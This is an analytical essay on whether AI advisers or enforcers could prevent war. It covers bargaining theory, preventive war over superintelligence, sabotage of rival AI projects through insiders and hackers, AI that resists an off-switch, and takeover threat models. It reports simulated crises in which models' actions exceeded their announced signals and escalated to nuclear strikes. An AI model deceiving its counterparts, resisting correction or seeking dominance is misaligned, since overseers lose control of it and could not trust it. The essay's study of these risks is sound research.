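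### What a mediator can do

An adviser who talks to both sides in confidence is a mediator, and economists have studied what mediators can achieve. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the theory, describes one case in which mediation has excellent prospects. If both sides know the true odds and are unsure only about each other's costs, a mediator can propose dividing the land in proportion to military strength. In the border example, A would get 60 and B would get 40. A prefers this to the 50 it expects from war, and B prefers it whether war would cost it 10 or 30, so neither side has to reveal its costs. An adviser whose estimate of the odds both governments trusted could make the same proposal.

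A may not want this kind of help. In the example where the president thought B probably dreaded war, demanding 90 was worth 74 to A on average, more than the 60 that the mediator offers. A state that can seize the land first and dare its rival to respond therefore has a reason to avoid the mediator.

The prospects are worse when military strength is secret. Suppose A cannot tell whether B would win a war with probability 0.7 or 0.2, and thinks the two equally likely. Each side again loses 10 by fighting. A strong B expects 60 from war, so a deal that always keeps the peace must give B 60. It must give a weak B 60 as well, because a weak B can claim to be strong. That leaves A with 40. But A expects 45 from fighting (20 against a strong B and 70 against a weak one), so A will not sign. Baliga and Sjöström prove that in such cases no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the sides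 can sign binding treaties. By their formula, the risk of war with these numbers is at least one in six under any procedure.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, ask how well a mediator can do when neither side knows the other's strength. Their mediator cannot enforce anything. It asks each side in private how strong it is and then proposes a split, which either side may reject. To see how this works, put some illustrative numbers into their formulas. The stake is 100 and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each side has a 40 per cent chance of being strong. Two equally strong states that fight can expect 40 each, while a strong state that fights a weak one can expect 60 and leaves it 20. A strong state that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52 from war, so it would turn down an even split. The mediator that keeps the risk of war as low as possible behaves like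 this:

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50:50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60:40 three times in four, and 50:50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50:50 in 37.5 per cent of cases, and otherwise gives up, after which they fight |

A strong state that receives an offer of 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. With these numbers both are equally likely, so the state expects 50 from fighting and may as well accept. War follows in 10 per cent of cases, compared with about 13 per cent in the best honest exchange without a mediator. This modest improvement comes entirely from concealment, because a weak state is more willing to admit its weakness to a mediator that will sometimes hide it.

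The mediator must sometimes give up on two strong states, because if it never did, every weak state would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator that cannot commit to giving up may do no better than direct talks.

A machine might be better than a person at following a rule that requires a mediator to abandon talks. Kydd (2003) objects in *Which Side Are You On?* that the mediator in theories relying on such a rule is really an "automaton", since a human being who wanted peace would not abandon talks while a settlement was within reach. Developers could build a system that follows the rule, and both governments could inspect the rule in advance. The system's owners would still find it hard not to intervene the first time it was about to end talks between two armed states.

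The system would also have to keep its reasoning secret. If the president's experts could trace why it had proposed 50:50, they would learn whether the prime minister had admitted to being weak. This secrecy conflicts with the demand that leaders be able to see how their adviser reached its conclusions. It also conflicts with an adviser's duty to its client. A president offered 50:50 will ask whether B is weak. A mediator can decline to answer, but an adviser that did so would be failing the president. If it revealed the weakness, the prime minister would have a reason to lie next time.

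### Whether leaders would believe a peacemaker

Kydd's main argument is that leaders have reason to distrust a mediator who cares only about preventing war. Such a mediator will want to tell each side that the other is determined to fight, because each side will then make concessions. The mediator has this incentive whether or not the warning is true, so a sensible leader ignores the warning. A leader will believe a call for restraint only from someone who shares the leader's aims to some degree, and who would have told the leader if the enemy had been bluffing.

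Kydd's examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously. Russia was on Serbia's side, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Two cases prove little, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the threat of invasion mattered little.

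The argument fits separate advisers, each loyal to its own government, better than a single shared adviser, which cannot take both sides in one dispute. Kydd notes that his mediator could equally well be an adviser, but also that whoever is closest to one side often knows least about the other. That would be true of a national adviser with no access to the rival's secrets.

Bias does not help a mediator with every task. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, considers mediators who try to persuade two parties to trust each other. In a single encounter, a mediator who favours either side is ineffective, and so is one who wants only cooperation. To be effective, the mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it, and not mind conflict too much.

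A mediator can also be believable because it has something to lose if it is caught lying. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democracies make more credible mediators because their media are more likely to expose a deception, and their leaders would be punished for it. An AI company that lied to one government might similarly lose the others as customers if anyone found out.

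Kydd's mediators lie because of what they want, and nobody can inspect what a diplomat wants. But if developers could show that an AI system reports its real estimate whatever the leader will do with it, the system would not need to take sides to be believed. They would have to train it to be honest even when honesty made war more likely, because a system trained above all to prevent war would have the same credibility problem as Kydd's peacemaker.

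### Advisers that reason alike

Ben Goldhaber is more hopeful in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. His first condition is that people trust AI advisers and turn to them. The second is that the advisers deserve this trust, by using reliable methods to find out what is true and avoiding self-deception. The third is that they share enough of their methods for different advisers, and the people they advise, to trust one another's reasoning. He argues that under these conditions the advisers would warn everyone about an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, if it really was dangerous, and humanity could coordinate to avoid it.

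Goldhaber writes mainly about the race to build AI, but one of his two scenarios resembles an international crisis. In it, governments are tempted to sabotage or attack one another's AI projects before anyone gains a decisive lead. Each government has an adviser that explains the situation and the likely result of each move, and each knows that the others are getting similar advice. He thinks this would turn the contest into a cooperative game. In the other scenario, the public has advisers too, and the race stops when a large majority of people around the world realise that they share the same view. Either scenario could work with separate national advisers instead of a single system, if their methods were similar enough.

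In a footnote, Goldhaber suggests that good methods might automatically be shared ones, because of a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities for everything, then learn different facts and revise their estimates by the rules of probability. If their current estimates of some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, then the two estimates must be equal.

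This seems well suited to the border crisis. If the president announces a probability of 0.8 and the prime minister announces 0.5, each should realise that the other has information they lack, and revise their estimate. If they keep announcing their new estimates honestly, they will eventually reach the same number without either having to reveal a war plan. Two copies of one model also start with more similar probabilities than any two people do, at least until someone adjusts one of the copies.

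The theorem applies to people who know each other's true estimates, but in a crisis each side has an incentive to misreport its own. If the president believes 0.6 but announces 0.8, and the prime minister accepts that figure, B will concede up to 90 instead of 70. Goldhaber does not rely on the theorem. He points out that the advisers will not be perfectly rational, so he makes shared methods a separate condition.

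He also gives his own reasons for doubt:

- Advisers might flatter users and entrench what they already believe (sycophancy).
- People might be unable to check whether the advice was wise.
- Companies might bias it, especially on the dangers of their own products.
- Many groups would claim falsely to have built truthful AI.
- People might gradually lose control to their advisers.
- Trustworthy advisers might take longer to build than merely clever ones.

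Sycophancy could do the most direct harm in the border case. If the system told the president 0.8 and the prime minister 0.5 because those were the numbers they wanted to hear, it would recreate the disagreement that made a deal impossible.

Goldhaber thinks there is a good chance of overcoming these problems. But even if they were overcome, his argument would have a gap, because two leaders who agree on every fact still want different things. In the original example, both can know that any split between 50 and 70 is better for them than war and still quarrel over the 20 in between, and an excellent adviser would help each of them bargain harder for it.

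### Better forecasts and weaker states

Accurate advice might also make some attacks more attractive. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that strong states will gain most from military forecasting, while weak states will be less able to escape it by varying their plans, so weak states will become easier to attack. But the post also argues that better prediction would leave a weak state with fewer secrets, which should make war between strong and weak states less likely. It predicts little change between great powers, because each would work to remain unpredictable.

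Fearon's arithmetic helps to reconcile the two arguments. Suppose forecasting raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 and cuts its costs from 10 to 2. A now expects 78 from war. If B does not know about the improvement, it still offers at most 70, and they reach no deal. If B has the same forecast, it will concede up to 90, and they can settle between 78 and 90. So private forecasts could cause a war that shared ones would prevent. But B would keep at most 22 in the settlement, when it might previously have kept 30 to 50. If every state used the same excellent adviser, there could be fewer wars because weak states would give in sooner.

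Prediction can help defenders too. The post says prediction will probably favour them for the next 5 to 15 years, mainly through early warning, though it also says that governments advertise their defensive tools and hide the others. It describes the fear that AI could locate a rival's nuclear weapons and so make a disarming attack thinkable, but calls this doubtful because nobody could confirm the predicted locations without risking a nuclear war.

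### Causes that advice leaves standing

The cases so far arose because one side lacked information. Wars can also begin between leaders who know everything relevant. Fearon calls one group of these cases commitment problems, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. States face the same problem when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, and each side still loses 10 by fighting. A surprise attack is worth 65 to A, so A will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. B will keep the peace only if A gets no more than 60. Any deal therefore leaves at least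 one of them better off attacking. Even if the adviser gave both leaders these exact figures, each would still have good reason to fear an attack.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war on its own. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Fearon thinks this advantage more often narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems harder to solve. A shared adviser could help a little by passing on warnings, which would make surprise attacks less likely to succeed.

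Concessions can create a commitment problem too. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar problem for a government that buys off rebels, who can spend the money on weapons. They note that a series of small, short-term deals can sometimes avoid this problem, if strength rises smoothly with wealth and each side can keep a short-term promise. An adviser could help design these deals. It could do less about a rising power that cannot credibly promise to stay moderate once it is strong, which is a serious problem in the race to build AI.

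Some leaders gain from wars that hurt their countries. Fearon thinks this is very important in practice, though he leaves it out of his theory. Suppose A's president personally bears only 2 of the costs and expects the war to rescue a failing career, which is worth 15. To the president, war is worth 60 − 2 + 15 = 73, more than the 70 that B will concede. A commenter on the post about prediction services gives the example of a dictator who goes to war to suppress dissent and may consolidate power even by losing. An AI system might tell people this, the commenter adds, but that would not stop the dictator. A private adviser might even recommend the war if the dictator asked how to stay in office. Advisers for the public, as in Goldhaber's other scenario, could do more good, but a dictator would have a strong reason to ban them.

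Some aims seem impossible to divide. Baliga and Sjöström cite work on sacred places, where each side may accept nothing less than complete control, and on pride and ideology. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, since states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns. In 238 BC Carthage avoided a war with Rome by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain. When France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over who should be king of Spain, nobody had suggested that the candidates alternate, because the public would not have accepted it. An adviser could help invent such compromises, but it would have a harder time making them acceptable at home.

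A state may also fight when it expects to lose. Fearon gives the Finns and the Chechens as possible examples of small nations that resisted a much larger power to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer. If they already expected to lose, they would have learned nothing new from an adviser's forecast of defeat.

### If the system could enforce deals

Giving the system the power to enforce agreements as well as suggest them might change nothing where secrets are the only cause of war. Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement prevents no more wars than a mediator who can only propose one, as long as both can commit to walking away. In their theory, the mediator prevents wars by concealing information, which doesn't require the power to enforce a settlement.

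Commitment problems are different, because they arise when nobody can enforce a promise. A system with modest powers might sometimes be enough to solve them. In the example with the first-strike advantage, no deal was possible because A wanted at least 65 and B would allow at most 60. Suppose each state deposits something worth 5 with the system and loses it if it attacks. A surprise attack is now worth 60 to A, and B will let A have up to 65, so both would accept any deal that gives A between 60 and 65. The system would need control of the deposits and a reliable way to tell who attacked, but it would not need an army. Cheap monitoring could also help. The post on prediction services suggests that states could replace grand treaties with short agreements that they check and renegotiate often.

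Larger problems would need larger penalties. To hold a great power to a promise for decades, the system would have to be able to hurt it badly or stop its army. It could then do more than enforce treaties that states had chosen to sign. In all the examples above, each side could refuse a deal and fight, so a deal had to be at least as good for each side as fighting. If the system could stop any attack, states would lose the option of fighting, and neither the odds of victory nor secrets about them would matter. Such a system would also be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

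States would then have a commitment problem with the system itself. They would need to believe that it, or whoever controlled it, would follow the rules after the states had lost the power to resist. The kill switches and divided control that Forethought proposes for a joint AGI project are meant to solve this kind of problem, but if any member can use a kill switch, a member can also disable the enforcer before breaking a treaty. An enforcer's mistakes would also matter more than an adviser's. If an adviser wrongly concludes that B fired first, the president can question the evidence or wait a day, whereas an enforcer would take B's deposit or attack its army.

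## Whether the contest to control such a system could cause war

A system that could stop wars would be very valuable to whichever state controlled it. So far the two states in the border dispute have quarrelled only over land. If state A were about to acquire the system, and owning it would make A much stronger, state B might attack while it still had a reasonable chance of winning, even if both leaders knew all the facts.

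### Attacking before the balance shifts

Political scientists call this a preventive war, one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose the disputed land is again worth 100, and everything the two states will dispute in later years is worth another 300. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.9 once it has the system. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner takes the land and gets its way in all the later disputes.

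If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most all of the land, worth 100. After that, B would expect only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 from a war, so A need not leave it more than 20 of the later stakes. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to B, which is less than the 150 it expects from fighting now, so B attacks.

Both sides would do better with a deal than with a war. If A gave up the land and promised B 60 of the later stakes, B would get 160. A would get 240, which is more than the 230 it expects from war. But once A had the system, it could leave B with 20 of those stakes and keep 280. B's prime minister can foresee this, so she has no reason to accept the promise.

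| If A gives B all the land today | B gets now | B gets later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the system and keeps its promise | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| A gets the system and breaks its promise | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Nobody gets the system | 100 | 110 | 210 |

An adviser could show both leaders this table and B would still attack. The adviser might even cause the war, because an honest one would have to tell the prime minister what the system would do to the balance of power if she had not already realised it.

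B has a motive to attack only if the shift in power is large. If the system raised A's chance of winning only to 0.75, B could expect 65 later and 165 in all, and A could offer it enough to prevent a war. Gradual shifts are also safer than sudden ones. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational states can often bargain their way through a steady change in power. A chatbot that gave a president slightly better briefings would not be worth a war. The danger comes from a system like the one in Forethought's scenario, which gives the first AGI project enough power to disarm everyone else.

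### How likely the advantage is

Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), applies Fearon's logic to superintelligence. Delaney thinks a country that developed it alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage". *Demonstrating Restraint* defines this as the ability to get its way through every kind of power, and to keep that position indefinitely. Nobody could then punish the country for breaking a treaty. If the country could guarantee to share the wealth and leave others alone, Delaney thinks rivals would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war, because they would not object to the superintelligence as such.

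A commenter who had studied the same question put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, mainly because nuclear retaliation is very hard to prevent. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product and its military uses to develop gradually, as those of computers did.

In the example, this disagreement could decide between war and peace. Suppose B is unsure whether A will gain the advantage. If A gives up all the land, B attacks only if it puts the chance above two in three. If A gives up half, B attacks at anything above one in nine. An estimate just over 50 per cent would therefore lead to war in the second case but not in the first, and an estimate below 10 per cent would lead to peace in both. (Delaney's figure also assumes that the country has already got superintelligence alone, so the overall chance would be lower.)

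Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for such an advantage. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon himself doubts that it could. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders who wrongly feared a disarming attack might still be quick to strike in a crisis.

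A shared adviser could remove B's reason to attack if Fearon is right and the adviser convinced both governments of this. But B would be unlikely to be reassured by a system that A was about to own.

### Whether states would really attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence invites an attack if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and if states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They take both assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and don't themselves claim that the first is true. A rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

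Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a country could race to build superintelligence without much risk of being attacked. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might hide the project, but the construction, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might expect to win, but they would expect this only in a very close race, which would leave no time to spare for safety. Spying might let rivals keep up, which would make an attack less likely but would also remove the lead the race was meant to secure. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly started military conflicts. This is weak evidence, because players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war.

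Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that leaders would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or may be unable to destroy a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

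The first of these doubts has weakened. The same paper quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who believes that has a motive to stop others from winning. The paper nevertheless says it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, though American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

History offers some support for their caution. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be much riskier than either.

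### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that feared a rival's project might try to sabotage it without starting a war. In the example, successful sabotage would keep A's chance of winning at 0.6 and raise the value of peace to B from 120 to as much as 210. If A expected sabotage, it might not start the project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. A worried state would begin by spying on the rival project. It might then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the model. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They argue that burying the data centres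 would not adequately protect a project. Construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, while insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project.

To keep this from growing into a war, they want governments to agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service. They also suggest joint off-switches. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better verification.

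The plan depends on sabotage working, and Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They cite *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay Delaney wrote with Peter Wildeford. Delaney takes the risk of war seriously but does not expect this deterrent to remove it. A project spread over many sites, as in Google DeepMind's training experiment, would also be harder to stop.

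Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks partly because they leave few traces, but an attack that looks like an ordinary fault delays a project without deterring anyone. An open attack gives a clear warning but also gives the victim a reason to retaliate. If the target already advised many governments, an attack could cut them off too and draw them into the dispute.

### Owning the system together

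Joint ownership would remove the motive for war most directly, as long as no owner could seize the system. In the example, A's chance of winning a war would stay at 0.6. B would accept 40 now and 110 later, and A would get 250, more than it expects from war. But if B did not interfere, A could keep the land, acquire the system alone and end up with 380. So A has reason to share only if it believes B would otherwise attack or sabotage the project.

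In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. Rendall and colleagues expect a joint AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium than in a national project. A consortium like Forethought's, which starts without China, would do little to reduce the most dangerous rivalry, between the United States and China, because China would see it as much like an American project.

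### Guarantees for outsiders

A could instead keep the system and try to make its promise believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this and finds that the usual methods work badly. Spending money to show good intentions proves little, because a state that planned to exploit its advantage would spend just as much to avoid being attacked first. Public promises work a little better, but voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries could do little to a much stronger state. Even a sincere promise might not survive a change of leader or the experience of having so much power.

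A deposit could work better. In the example, A gains 40 by breaking its promise, so B could trust A if A would also lose something worth more than 40 by breaking it. The paper suggests that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. But the deposit must still matter after superintelligence has made its owner rich, and a sum that is enormous today might be trivial by then. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host at the same time as the country it had made the promise to.

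Developers could also try to build the promise into the system by training it to refuse to help conquer another state. Delaney considers this a strong remedy if it can be made to work. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals fully reliable, and anyone with the model's weights can cheaply remove them. The system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks this rule. Developers who found a way to make a rule permanent could also use it to lock in a bad rule.

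Benefits can help prevent war if B receives them before A has the system. B expects 120 from peace and 150 from war, so an extra 30 today, in money or technology that A could not take back, would make up the difference. A promise of wealth after A has the system would not work, because A could break it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* presents guarantees as more promising when rivals are unsure what will happen. A guarantee then only has to make B confident enough not to attack until B catches up or the danger passes in some other way. This seems the most realistic use for such guarantees. They would be least reliable when a state was certain that its rival was about to gain total superiority, which is when it would have the strongest reason to attack.

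### Verifying an agreement not to build it

Better information alone cannot remove B's motive to attack. If inspectors confirmed that A was about to get the system, they would confirm B's reason for attacking. Delaney, who favours more openness about AI capabilities, admits that openness could backfire in this way. Verification helps when there is a limit to check, such as an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence yet.

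Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement could hold because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so the agreement could hold even if inspections were far from perfect.

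The result depends heavily on the value of racing while the rival holds back. If that value were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman keep the figure low because the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, or a small group might use it to take over the country. A leader who felt sure of avoiding both would put the figure much higher, and inspections would not persuade that leader to hold back.

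Checking compliance would also be difficult. Katzke and Futerman expect the largest data centres to be easy to spot, but they acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient methods could change this. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A government would have to open its declared projects to inspection and also prove that it had no secret ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. According to its preamble, the treaty's stability relies on the ability to verify compliance.

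Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors. A system could examine code inside a data centre and report only whether the project had broken the rules, whereas a human inspector might pass on secrets. Both states would have to trust the system, but they would not have to give it their war plans or follow its advice. A shared inspector may therefore be easier to agree on than a shared adviser.

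### A universal peace treaty

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) propose a treaty to make the world more peaceful before superintelligence arrives. They fear that a state might use a superintelligence to fight for world domination, or that the superintelligence might fight for domination itself. The treaty would commit states to end existing wars and prevent new ones, and a separate convention would cover cyberweapons and AI. The proposal also aims to prevent a pre-emptive war against a superintelligence that is not hostile. It relies on a theory called conforming instrumentalism, which holds that states join treaties partly out of self-interest and partly because other states expect it. Carayannis and Draper hope that the treaty might also influence a superintelligence, if it valued peace and behaved as the theory says states do.

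The treaty's main weakness in the example is that B would give up its only protection in exchange for another promise from A. B attacks because it expects A to break its promises once nobody can punish it. The United Nations Charter already requires states to refrain from using force, yet costly conflicts between states continue, as Carayannis and Draper acknowledge. A new treaty might make aggression more embarrassing, which could matter when the stakes are modest but would matter much less to a government that feared for its survival.

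In an earlier draft, Draper (2020) conceded that the strategy could not cope with non-state actors, a serious gap while private companies build the most advanced AI. In a later chapter, Carayannis and Draper (2023) warn that a Chinese superintelligence might follow very different principles from an American or Russian one, and that one state might attack another to stop it from getting such a system. The treaty would have a better chance alongside joint control or credible guarantees, but most of the reduction in risk would come from those measures.

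### War between people and the system

All these remedies depend on people controlling the system. Goldstein asks what would happen if AI systems had goals that conflicted with people's, could plan for an opponent's likely actions, and were about as powerful as humanity. He argues that the causes of war between states would be especially strong between such systems and humanity.

Each side would find it hard to judge who would win. Nobody can convert an AI's test scores into its odds in a war, and there would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People might assume that machines could never resist them, and so feel certain of winning. The AI systems would also keep improving, perhaps in sudden jumps, which would give people a reason to attack before the systems became stronger. The AI systems might expect this and attack first. A compromise over an off-switch would be especially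 hard to reach, because an AI that accepted an off-switch would lose much of its power to resist later demands.

Such a war might also be hard to limit. States can sometimes avoid total war by recognising obvious stopping points, such as a coastline, or by sparing each other's civilians. AI systems might have no territory or civilians of their own, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

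Goldstein leaves out AI that is far stronger than humanity, because the outcome of a conflict with it would not be in doubt. A system that governed the world and could stop any army would probably be that strong. His argument therefore applies best to the years when the system was taking over, when it would be strong enough to alarm governments but they could still hope to defeat it. Governments could keep a working off-switch, but the system would then be less able to enforce treaties. Before giving up the switch, they would have to be sure of the system's goals, because they might never get another chance to correct them.

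A single governing system could end wars between states but create a conflict with the people it governed. That conflict would not be inevitable. Goldstein assumes that the system's goals conflict with people's goals, but if developers could make the system reliably follow agreed rules, it would have no reason of its own to fight, though people could still fight one another over who wrote the rules.

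Some of Goldstein's remedies conflict with having a single system. He suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that it would be harder for them to combine against people, and giving each one a strong loyalty to a particular country. Putting identical copies of one adviser in every capital would do the opposite. He would also limit how fast AI improves, which would delay a system strong enough to police the world. Separate national systems would be safer in this respect, but states would still compete, and B would still have to worry that A's system might pull ahead.

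## How AI models perform in simulated crises and forecasting contests

A shared adviser could prevent wars only if it gave good advice in a crisis. Nobody can safely test that in a real crisis, so researchers test models in simulated ones or score their predictions about real events. Simulations show what a model recommends under pressure, but there are no correct answers to compare its recommendations with. Researchers can check forecasts against what happened, though few questions in forecasting contests are about what a leader should do.

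### Three models with nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Newer models have superseded all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the superpowers of the early Cold War, with one stronger in nuclear weapons and the other in conventional forces.

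On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (the move it announced) and an action (the move it made). The two could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

Separating signals from actions made it possible to measure deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels, which include nuclear threats, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. This habit might be useful in an adviser to one side, but it would be alarming in a mediator.

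Claude reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures cover every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats to destroy cities. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the game raised an already extreme choice to the maximum.

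GPT-5.2 escalated much more when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17 per cent of games. With one, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold in all of them. In one 20-turn game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, when it was losing. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional weapons. A government that had tested the model only in games without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

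The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a plot to overthrow the government or an imminent nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. Threats seldom made the opponent back down. Models gave 285 explicit warnings that a particular move would bring a response, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them.

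Some of this stubbornness comes from the rules. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the final score counted only territory. Real states have a bargaining range because war destroys things they value, and the game represented little of that loss. The instructions also discouraged compromise. In one scenario, leaders were told they would lose their allies if they backed down, and in another that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". So the games are good evidence that models will escalate when told to win a contest of this kind, but much weaker evidence about what a model would advise if a president asked how to avoid a war.

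The accidents are more informative about what a shared adviser might add. In 18 of the 21 games, an accident made at least one move more aggressive than the model had chosen. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. The instructions invited models to tell the opponent, but none did so explicitly, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An adviser to both states could tell one leader that the other's strike was an accident. That leader would still need a reason to believe it, since a leader who had attacked deliberately would also want the adviser to call it an accident.

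### A model against its own copy

In three of the games, the same model led both states. These are the closest Payne comes to testing one adviser on both sides.

| Model on both sides | Deadline | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | No | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

One copy of Claude led a rising power and another led the established power it was challenging. On turn 5, with the rising power close to defeat, one copy wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes. Two turns later, the rising power threatened its rival's cities, the rival made a weaker nuclear threat, and the rising power won the game.

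The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost territory, but neither had won when the game reached its 40-turn limit. It was the only one of the 21 games in which neither side crossed the threshold for nuclear use.

Goldhaber hoped that advisers who reasoned alike would cooperate, but in these games the models' inclinations seem to have mattered more than their similarity. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were cautious and stayed that way, which fits Goldhaber's hope, while the two copies of Claude were aggressive and fought. Each copy of Claude treated the other's threats as credible, and Payne argues that this made them escalate sooner, because each predicted the other's actions with confidence.

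Each model played only one game against its own copy, which is very little evidence. The most important test is also missing, because GPT-5.2 was most dangerous when it faced a deadline but never played its own copy under one. The copies had opposing goals and no shared memory, and could communicate only through their announcements, so they resembled two national advisers running on the same model. The games did not test how a true shared adviser would behave, which might know what both leaders had asked or have instructions to look for a settlement.

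### One question at a time

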